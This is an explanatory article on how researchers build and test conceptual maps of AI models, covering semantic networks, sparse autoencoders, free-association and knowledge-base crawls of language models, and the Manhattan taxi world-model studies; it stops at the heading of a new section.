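# Conceptual maps of AI models: how they are built, tested and compared with human concepts

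## What a conceptual map of an AI model is

A conceptual map describes what a person or an AI model has learned as a set of concepts and the relations between them. It is usually a graph, with the concepts as nodes and the relations as links. A small map of someone's knowledge of animals might have nodes for dog, wolf and animal, "is a" links from dog and wolf to animal, and a plain link between dog and wolf because they are alike. Psychologists and teachers have drawn such graphs of human knowledge since the 1960s. Researchers now also draw them for artificial neural networks, particularly large language models, which power chatbots and learn by predicting the next word across huge collections of text.

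A language model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, not in "is a" links written by a programmer, so anyone who wants a conceptual map has to infer it. They can do this from the model's answers or from the values it computes while producing them. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from the study of people and predates the models.

### Semantic networks, concept maps and mental models

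In the 1960s M. Ross Quillian wrote a program, the Teachable Language Comprehender, that stored the meanings of words as a graph. The psychologist Allan Collins thought it might describe human memory, and the two developed it into a theory of memory. In their semantic network, the nodes are concepts and the links are relations of meaning, such as "a terrier is a dog", "a dog is a mammal" and "a dog has legs". The network stores each property with the most general concept it applies to. "Breathes" is stored with "animal", so to find out whether a terrier breathes, one follows the links up from "terrier" to "animal".

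According to Langston's lecture notes, *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, that design predicts that people will take longer to verify a sentence when they have to travel more links, so "a canary is a bird" should take longer than "a canary is a canary". Langston is less sure that people store each property only once, because Quillian's computer had little memory to spare and the brain may not have that problem. Other timing results fitted the hierarchy badly. People could come up with an example of a bird as fast as an example of an animal, as if they went straight to the category name. A graph can be right about which relations hold but wrong about how the system stores or reaches them, and the same problem arises with AI models.

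In 1972, Joseph Novak's group at Cornell was interviewing children about science over a period of years. The group could not see from the transcripts exactly how a child's understanding had changed, so they drew that understanding as a concept map. *The Theory Underlying Concept Maps and How to Construct Them* (Novak and Cañas, 2006) defines a concept as a regularity that someone perceives in events or objects and marks with a label. A line joins two concepts, and words on the line turn the pair into a statement, such as "plants need water". General concepts go at the top, specific ones go below, and cross-links join distant parts of the map. Every map answers a focus question, usually with 15 to 25 concepts, and a different question would give a different map of the same person's knowledge.

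Concept maps are good for exposing mistakes. Novak and Cañas describe interviews at Harvard in which 21 of 23 graduates, alumni and faculty could not explain why there are seasons, although by their count the explanation takes only eleven concepts. One graduate, who had just taken a course on planetary motion, thought that the earth is nearer the sun in summer, which would appear on a concept map as a single wrong link.

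Mental models are different. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time to predict what will happen. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a hand-cranked machine of shafts and gears that predicts the tides correctly even though it looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

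Philip Johnson-Laird's later theory asks for more likeness than that: a mental model should share the structure of the situation as far as possible. His example, from Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, has five objects. Four statements fix their places: A is left of B, B is left of C, D stands in front of A, and E stands in front of C. Where is D in relation to E? None of the four statements mentions both, but anyone who pictures the layout can read the answer off:

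```
A   B   C
D       E
```

One could also reach the answer by applying rules of logic to the four statements. Johnson-Laird's evidence that people don't reason this way comes from a variant in which E stands in front of B. The logical proof is then shorter, because it no longer needs the step from A through B to C, so people who reasoned by rules should find the problem easier. Experiments found no reliable difference in difficulty. Such problems were much harder when the description fitted two different layouts.

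A map lists relations, whereas a mental model can be run to predict something that nobody put in. The distinction is not completely sharp, because a semantic network can derive "a terrier breathes", which no one stored, if it is given the rule that properties pass down "is a" links. But that rule is not part of the map. An accurate list of an AI model's relations does not show whether the model can use them to work out a new case, and an AI model that predicts well may, like the tide machine, contain nothing that resembles a map of its subject.

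### Activations, directions and neurons

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the result and sends the output on. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for each word it processes, and these can represent a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 512 dimensions.

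Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in an image classifier responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben reviewed the evidence for one-neuron concepts more widely in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) and judged it very weak.

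The main alternative treats concepts as directions in the space of activations, where one direction can involve many neurons. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a program represents words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Researchers call a direction a feature when it responds to one recognisable kind of input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a network works this way, each feature has its own direction, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

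A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature also registers weakly as several others. The interference is low if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network with five features to represent in only two dimensions. When all five features were common, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features rare, it represented more of them, with some interference. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

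Superposition is not the only possible reason for a neuron to have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that never occur together, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts that word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average error (in the usual logarithmic measure) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in the first two situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes, such as features that are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Whatever the cause, a map that uses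 single neurons as nodes will have many nodes with several meanings.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The usual tool for finding better nodes is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small, separate network learns to rewrite the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, without changing the model itself.

The SAE first encodes. From the activations **x** it computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and sets negative values to zero. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the strength of feature *i* is

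$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, the two **b** terms are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then it reconstructs:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature *i*. For the word "wolf" in an article about Alaska, the sum might contain a lot of the "wolf" direction, some of "snow", a little of "nature writing", and none of the thousands of other entries.

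That so few features take part is a result of the training. The SAE learns by making two things small at once:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term is the squared gap between the activations and their reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The other term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly, whereas a common variant, TopK, keeps a fixed number of them. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this makes SAEs easier to compare.

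The task would be hopeless without the requirement that only a few features be active at once, because there are far more feature strengths to find than activations to find them from. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They deliberately avoided stronger algorithms, because a strong enough method might find features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access. A map of those features would describe the data better than it would describe the model.

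An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model read them and write a short description, as in *Xetrieval* (2026), a study of search systems. The label "wolf" is therefore an interpretation of those examples. The dictionary is also only one of those possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes more generally that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, while recovering the intended structure is a separate goal that needs its own test.

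### Nodes, links and what the map claims

The mapmaker chooses what the nodes and links represent. A node can be a word in the model's answers, a neuron, an SAE feature or a group of features. A link can be a statement the model accepts, an association between words, a small angle between two directions, a tendency to be active on the same texts (co-activation), or an effect of one feature on another. These choices affect what the graph means more than how it looks. The dog, wolf and animal graph from the beginning of this section could mean any of the following.

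- The model gives these answers. Someone asked it whether a wolf is an animal, whether a dog is, and how alike dogs and wolves are, and drew a link wherever the reply was yes or the rating was high. The claim covers the model's behaviour under those questions, in that wording.
- The model's features are arranged like this. The "dog" and "wolf" directions lie close together, say, and the "animal" feature is active on nearly every text where either of the others is. The evidence is a set of measurements on activations.
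- One concept causes another. If a researcher turns the "wolf" feature down by hand and the "animal" feature weakens in response, the link stands for an influence. Such a change by hand is an intervention.

Any of these can hold while another fails. A model may answer every question about wolves and animals correctly even though its "animal" feature doesn't activate on texts about wolves, because the narrower "wolf" feature activates in its place. This is called absorption. The "dog" and "animal" features may also be active together on thousands of texts without either influencing the other, since both respond to the same words earlier in the sentence. Because co-activation can't show whether one feature influences another, researchers use attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one another on a single prompt.

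Freiesleben's definition of representation makes a similar distinction. It says that part of a network represents a concept if that part becomes active on instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. An arrangement alone can meet only the first condition, because testing the second requires intervening on the network.

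He also cites a well-known failure that shows why both are there: an image classifier may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Its answers are right on the usual photographs, so the "wolf" node in a map of its answers seems sound. A map of its activations will also label a unit "wolf", because that unit is active on many pictures of wolves. The node should have been labelled "snow", but this becomes clear only when someone paints out the snow or shows the network a wolf on grass.

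### Why people want such maps

Which claim has to be true depends on how the map is used. Mapping a model's answers, much as Novak did with schoolchildren, can be enough to find a false belief about the seasons, but finding a shortcut like the snow requires looking inside the model and running a test. Bricken and colleagues list inspection among the uses of a good set of features, since one could monitor a network for a particular feature and see when it becomes active. Monitoring requires the feature to be reliably active when its concept is present, whether or not it causes anything. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour predictably by changing the values of some features, depends on the causal claim, which a map of answers or of angles can't establish.

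Some researchers hope to learn new concepts from the models. Freiesleben thinks networks probably acquire some human concepts and some that no person uses, such as textures in images that help predict what a picture shows. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. To tell an unfamiliar concept from a mapping error, researchers need measurements of how people's own concepts are organised. Unfamiliar concepts are also harder to name, because people have no ready word for them. *Position* treats a feature as interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and it specifies concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. For an unfamiliar concept, researchers have to work out that description from the examples on which the feature is active.

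## Building a map from what a model says or does

Many of the most capable language models are available only as a service that takes in text and sends text back. Anyone who wants to map such a model has to work from its replies, much as a psychologist works from a person's. Unlike a psychologist, a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, each time in a new session with no memory of the others.

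### Free association

In free association, the mapmaker gives the model a cue word and asks for only the first word that comes to mind. The mapmaker repeats the prompt many times and draws a link from the cue to each different reply. Each link's weight is the share of replies with that word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is given the cue "doctor" 100 times and replies "nurse" 43 times. The link from "doctor" to "nurse" then has a weight of 0.43. The other replies are "hospital" (26 times), "patient" (14), "medicine" (9), "lawyer" (4) and four more words once each. The cue "lawyer", also given 100 times, gets "court" (48), "judge" (27), "money" (12), "suit" (7), "doctor" (3) and three more words once each.

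"Doctor" and "lawyer" now have a link in each direction, with different weights. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, built such networks for two openly available models, Mistral and Llama 3. They ignored direction and kept the larger weight, which here is 0.04. They also removed links that rested on a single reply, and then kept only the largest connected piece of the graph. In the invented example, the cut-off for weak links has a large effect:

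| Links kept | Links | Words | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Weight above 0.01 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Weight 0.05 or more | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Weight 0.10 or more | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Dropping the single replies only tidies the graph. Raising the cutoff to 0.05 removes one more link, the only one between medicine and law. A mapmaker who then kept only one connected piece would lose one of the two professions.

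That link is based on four replies. If the model's true chance of answering "doctor" with "lawyer" is 4%, the link would stay in about 37% of repeat runs of 100 requests, because "lawyer" would appear five times or more. The standard error of a weight *w* after *n* repeats is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$, or about 0.05 for the "nurse" link, and halving it takes four times as many requests. It is safer to draw the graph at several cut-offs and trust only the features that appear at every one.

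Abramski and colleagues took their cue words from Small World of Words, a collection of more than 3 million human responses to about 12,000 cues. Giving a model each cue 100 times would take 1.2 million very short requests.

### Ratings, choices and lists of properties

Free association can link two words through many kinds of relationship. "Doctor" may be linked to "nurse" because they work together and to "hospital" because doctors work there, but neither is much like a doctor. A map of similarity therefore has to be based on questions about similarity.

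The direct method is to ask the model to rate how similar two concepts are. The prompt might ask how alike a dog and a wolf are on a scale from 1 to 7, and request only a number. Ten requests per pair is a reasonable start, with the dog first in five and the wolf first in the other five because the order can affect the answer. The average rating becomes the weight of the link between the two concepts. A set of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 concepts have 499,500 pairs and require almost 5 million requests. The ratings also tend to cluster on a few whole numbers, which leaves many pairs tied.

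In an odd-one-out task, which needs no rating scale, researchers give the model three words, such as "dog", "wolf" and "table", and ask which is least like the other two. The answer "table" counts as one vote for a link between "dog" and "wolf". The weight of that link is the share of all triplets containing both words in which the model picks the third word. A set of 1,000 concepts has about 166 million possible triplets, so researchers ask about a sample and fit a statistical model that predicts the remaining choices. They should randomise the word order for each request, since the model being tested may favour the first or last word.

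Listing properties takes far fewer requests. Researchers ask the model for the properties of a wolf in short phrases, perhaps 20 times, so a thousand concepts need only 20,000 requests. They link each property to "wolf" with a weight equal to the share of lists that mention it. They can also link two concepts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of properties they share divided by the number of different properties in the two lists combined. If the list for "wolf" is *has fur, has four legs, howls, hunts* and the list for "dog" is *has fur, has four legs, barks, is a pet*, they share two properties out of six, which gives a weight of 0.33. Most of the work comes after the lists are collected, when someone has to decide whether phrases such as "has fur" and "is furry" are the same property.

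Abramski and colleagues had each model list the senses of a word and define each one, then linked the word to the words in its definitions, so "doctor" might be linked to "person", "licensed" and "medicine". They also asked for synonyms, opposites, broader terms and narrower terms for each sense, which might link "doctor" to "medical professional" and "cardiologist". They kept these two networks and the free associations as separate layers over the same cue words, because a link means something different in each.

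### Crawling a knowledge base out of a model

All these procedures start from a list of concepts the mapmaker chose, so they can't find anything the mapmaker didn't think to ask about. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lets the model supply the list. The result is called GPTKB, after "knowledge base", a store of facts in a fixed format.

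Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for facts in the form of triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). They started with Bush, an American engineer who wrote about linked documents in 1945, and requested all the facts the model could give about him. Their prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, with an empty list for subjects unknown to the model. They used a second prompt to have the model pick out the names among the objects, such as MIT, and then requested facts about each new name. Early attempts without this filter had drifted into translations and facts about words.

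The crawl extended ten steps from Bush and queried the model once about each of 5.8 million names. For half of them, the model returned an empty list. The other 2.9 million yielded 101 million triples in 27 hours. The project cost $3,500 in fees, including trial runs.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 triples, searched the web for each one, and had a different model judge whether the results supported it. The model judged 31% of the triples to be supported, 61% plausible but unconfirmed, 1% implausible and 7% false. Web results confirmed that 74% of the entities exist. Some of the others were clearly invented, including a numbered series of fictional officers and a wife for the cartoonist Jorge Cham.

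The entries often disagree because each request was run without the results of the others. The river Elbe appears under five names, three with a length of 1,094 km and two with 1,091 km. The crawl produced 788,000 different names for relations, and merging those with similar wording still left 567,000. Of 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the other direction. The other 310,000 may lack one because each prompt covered one person, and a prompt about a little-known husband or wife may have returned an empty list. The gaps therefore don't show that the model would label those marriages false.

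The group has since run the crawl on two larger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for version 2.0.

| | GPTKB (2024) | v1.5 (2025) | 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
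| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Fees | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Automatic check: true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Automatic check: false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

From the first version to the second, the shares of true and false triples both rose because far fewer triples were rated "plausible". Those two columns are therefore a poor measure of how much better the larger model was. For version 2.0, people also checked 200 triples and found 94.5% true and 2% false.

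Version 2.0 took so long because the program tries to identify what each name refers to during the crawl. In the earlier versions, the city of Munich and the film *Munich* were one node. Now every entity has a number and a short description. When a name comes up, the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and gives their descriptions, and the triple containing the name, to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini then selects one of the five, or classifies the entity as new or the match as undecided. A further check covers names that many entities share, such as "Faculty of Law", which is the name of 309 entities.

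Hu and colleagues report that this turned 2.3 million names into 1.6 million entities. If names alone identified the nodes, the knowledge base would list 365 members of the Eurozone. It lists 30, and the real number was 21. In hand checks of 100 cases each, 98 merges of identical names were correct, compared with 91 merges of different names. The project's website, described in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), shows the candidates and the prompt behind each decision, so a reader can look up why "The Big Apple" was merged with New York City. The same paper reports that the share of triples judged true falls from 92.8% to 80% if the judge sees the subject's name without its description.

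GPT-5-mini makes these merges, so when it wrongly merges two people, the map will look as if GPT-5.1 had confused them.

The run took 47.7 million requests at about 0.015 cents each. At that price, the 1.2 million free-association requests above would cost less than $200.

### Wording, temperature and repeated runs

The wording of a prompt can affect the map. The first GPTKB prompt mentioned 5 or 10 facts for obscure subjects and 50 to 100 for famous ones, and the number of triples per entity peaks at 10 (860,000 entities) and 50 (66,000 entities). These peaks probably reflect the prompt rather than how much the model knows. Hu and colleagues accept that a better prompt might bring out more, and treat their result as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. The remedy is to run several versions of the prompt and keep the links that most of them produce. In a rating task, these versions should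 include one with the scale reversed.

The other setting to watch is the sampling temperature. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the temperature *T* controls how closely the choice of word follows those probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Below 1, likely words become more likely and the rest less so, and near 0 the model almost always gives the most likely word. If the replies to "doctor" in the invented example reflect the probabilities at *T* = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise "nurse" from 43 replies in 100 to about 66 and cut "lawyer" from 4 to fewer than 1, so the link between medicine and law would usually be missing even before a cut-off was applied. *Word Synchronization Challenge* (Cazalets and Dambre, 2025) used a temperature of 1.2 to get more varied replies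 in a word-association game between models. A mapmaker who wants the weights to match the model's own probabilities should use 1, switch off any other limits on sampling, and report the setting.

Crawls seem to be less sensitive to temperature than free association. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small versions of GPTKB on single topics, so the whole study cost about $80. Ten runs on ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0 found an average of 1,670 entities each. Between two runs, the names had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.33, although 58% of the names in one run had a counterpart with nearly the same meaning in the other. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed these figures (0.32 and 57%), and starting from a different entity made just as little difference. Temperature may matter less because a crawl records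 whether a fact comes up, while free association records how often.

The number of entities found depended heavily on the language of the prompt. The Turkish run found 412, while the Italian run had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The Italian run was still producing new variants of names it already had, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Crawls of three other models, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken, had not finished after 96 hours either. Giordano and Razniewski did not vary the wording within a language, so their results don't show whether wording also has an effect.

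Because results vary between runs, they repeat the crawl and keep what recurs. When they kept only the entities common to three runs and compared them with those common to three other runs, the share of near-identical meanings rose from 58% to 75%. For their published knowledge bases, they kept every triple that appeared in at least three of ten runs. This filtering loses rarer knowledge, which varies more between runs. Names missing from Wikidata, a large volunteer-edited knowledge base, had a similarity of only 0.22 between runs, compared with 0.51 for the best-known quarter of names.

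### Published norms in the training data

Psychologists publish the replies and ratings they collect from people, and language models train on huge amounts of public text. A model may therefore have trained on human responses to the same cue a researcher gives it. Abramski and colleagues' human and model responses are on a public web page, so later models may also train on associations produced by earlier ones.

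A model that has learned the published human norms is most misleading when someone compares its map with people's concepts, since the two may agree for that reason alone. This is probably a bigger problem for ratings than for word associations. A similarity norm is one number per pair, which a model could recall directly. To reproduce an association norm, the model would have to match how often people gave each response, for example by answering "nurse" in 43 of 100 separate sessions.

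A quick way to check whether a model has seen a published table is to paste in the first rows and ask for the next ones. If the model continues the table word for word, the table was in its training data, but a failure to do so doesn't prove that it wasn't. A better remedy is to collect human replies to cues that appear in no published set, and compare how well the model matches people on the new cues and the old ones. If the new cues are equally common words and the agreement is clearly lower, part of the original match probably came from memory. For similarity judgements, one can also invent objects and describe them in the prompt.

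### The taxi model and its street map

Even a stable, uncontaminated map of replies may not describe what the model uses to produce them. In the best-known demonstration, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next turn in routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". One model learned from shortest paths based on taxi trips, another from 91 million random walks.

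Both models did extremely well by the usual measure, producing a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The researchers then generated routes between 6,400 pairs of places with the random-walk model and tried to draw a street map that fitted them. Their program followed real streets where possible and added a new street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors did not explain this, because the program drew a map much closer to the real one when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's.

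Legal next turns are weak evidence of a map because so many turns are legal. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their stricter test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. A perfect map scores 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-path model 0.10. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on a similar test with seating puzzles, although it solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues.

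The shortest-path model also failed in practice. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. But the random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked at how a model generalises when it learns something new. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way and not another. For a board game, their test gives each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trains the model on a few labelled games, and looks at its predictions for the rest. It repeats this with many sets of labels. If φ(*x*) is the true position after the moves *x*, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label the model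 predicts after training on the data *D*, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same label to games that reach the same position, and D-IB is high if it tends to give different labels to different positions. A model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so both measures are needed. On the board game Othello, the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself.

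In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for new solar systems. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces, using a small set of examples. If the model had learned something like Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces well. But its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the data the researchers used.

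There is now evidence, though, that the taxi model's map was not at fault. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found directions in the random-walk model's activations for nearly all the intersections and, less completely, for the streets between them. The model also uses these directions. When the researchers changed the activations so that the taxi's encoded position was next to its destination, the model took the turn that would finish the journey from there. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

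According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in superposition, so the directions that represent them overlap. The test routes joined places a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, and the signal for the current position weakens far into a long route. Another intersection can then become the most active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Removing the interference caused by the overlap reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

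This finding doesn't overturn the 2024 results about behaviour, since a model that loses track of its position is unreliable even if its map is good. Beckmann and colleagues also analysed the random-walk model, not the shortest-path model that did badly on detours and may well have a poor map. But the impossible streets did not reflect what the random-walk model had stored. Researchers who have only a model's replies can test whether its knowledge carries over to a second task that needs the same knowledge, as Vafa and colleagues did with the detours. Beckmann and colleagues needed the model's activations to tell whether it had a bad map or was using a good one badly.

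## Building a map from a model's internal features

The researchers who found the taxi model's map had a list of Manhattan's intersections and could look for each one in the model's activations. Nobody has such a list for a general language model, so anyone building a map from its internal features has to choose the nodes first, then the links.

### Labelled examples, neurons or SAE features

Researchers who already have a list of concepts can use labelled examples to look for each one. For the concept of wolves, the simplest method is to take the model's average activations on texts about wolves and subtract its average activations on other texts. The difference is a direction already labelled with the concept, and it is easy to check on new texts.

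d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, used labels to find out which layers of a network represent a concept. The network read short biographies of painters and predicted whether any major museum had their work. For each layer, d'Aquin sorted the activations into a grid of 15 by 15 cells, arranged so that similar activations fell into the same cell or one nearby. A concept such as "French painter" could then have its own pattern on the grid. To compare it with the pattern for painters in general, d'Aquin settled on relative entropy:

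$$D = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of French painters who fall into cell *j* and $q_j$ is the share of all painters who do. *D* is zero if the two sets of shares are the same. French painters seemed to stand out more in the network's last layer than in its first. But there were only 151 of them for 225 cells, so 151 painters picked at random would also have a *D* above zero. Random groups of the same size are therefore the right comparison.

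With labelled examples, as with a fixed list of questions, researchers find only what they thought to look for. This method can also lead to the same error as the husky classifier's. If most of the texts about wolves mention snow, the "wolf" direction will partly represent snow.

Using single neurons as the map's nodes requires no labels or extra training. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them adds no approximation error. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so one node's links may belong to different concepts.

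An SAE does not need a list of concepts chosen in advance, and its features usually have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons do. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or part of a word). The active features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so a map of these features leaves out up to 35% of it. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This leaves the largest dictionary with about 12 million possible nodes.

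For a handful of known concepts, using labelled examples takes fewer resources than using SAEs and is easier to check. SAEs are better for exploring, and researchers can then use a few labelled texts to find which SAE features are active on a familiar concept.

### Feature splitting

Features get narrower as a dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for terriers, sheepdogs and dog shows. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Literature Review*, an online summary of Templeton and colleagues' study, gives an example in which features for San Francisco neighbourhoods split into finer ones in the larger dictionaries.

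*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting in terms of sets. It treats a concept as a set of data points, such as all the texts about dogs, and examines how well that set matches the set of texts on which a feature is active. After a split, several features each cover part of the set that one feature used to cover.

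The number of nodes on a map therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the model. A map with one "dog" node and a map with twelve can both be accurate, so counting nodes won't show how much information about dogs the model contains. Researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes and see which parts of the map appear in all of them, or they can group narrow features and use each group as a node. Neither approach shows how a narrow feature relates to a broader one, which requires separate methods.

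### Naming the features

Dictionaries of this size have far too many features for people to name by hand, so language models usually write the descriptions. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these descriptions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described feature 28433 of an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as "terms related to immunology".

Templeton and colleagues checked four of their feature names by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activating texts for each. A grade of 0 meant the name had nothing to do with the text, and a 3 meant it clearly described the part that activated the feature. The names fitted nearly all the texts with strong activations, but the fit got worse as activations weakened. For example, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues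 had picked four features that were easy to interpret, so the grades don't show how good a typical name is.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues are less worried about weak activations because strong ones have the most influence on what the model does. That is a fair answer for steering the model, but not for building a map that links features active together and counts any activation above zero. Most of the evidence for this feature's links might then come from texts about something else. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to ignore activations below about half of a feature's maximum. The exact cut-off is debatable, but mapmakers should use the same one for naming features and linking them.

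A feature's name can also be too narrow. One feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python and two other programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence, so it didn't detect typos in general. It also responded to division by zero and to calling a function with the wrong kind of input. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they artificially increased the feature's activation on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they decreased it on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

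It is harder to test whether a feature is active on every text that fits its name, partly because the test requires an unbiased set of texts about the concept. The researchers did confirm that the bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

Zhang and colleagues show that searching from concept to feature and from feature to concept can also give different answers. Suppose a feature is active on 180 texts, of which 90 are about dogs, 80 about other pets and 10 about something else. If no other feature covers dogs better, a search for a feature to match the "dog" node will return this one, but someone who starts from the feature and reads its examples will call it "pets".

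### Concepts that form a curve or a surface

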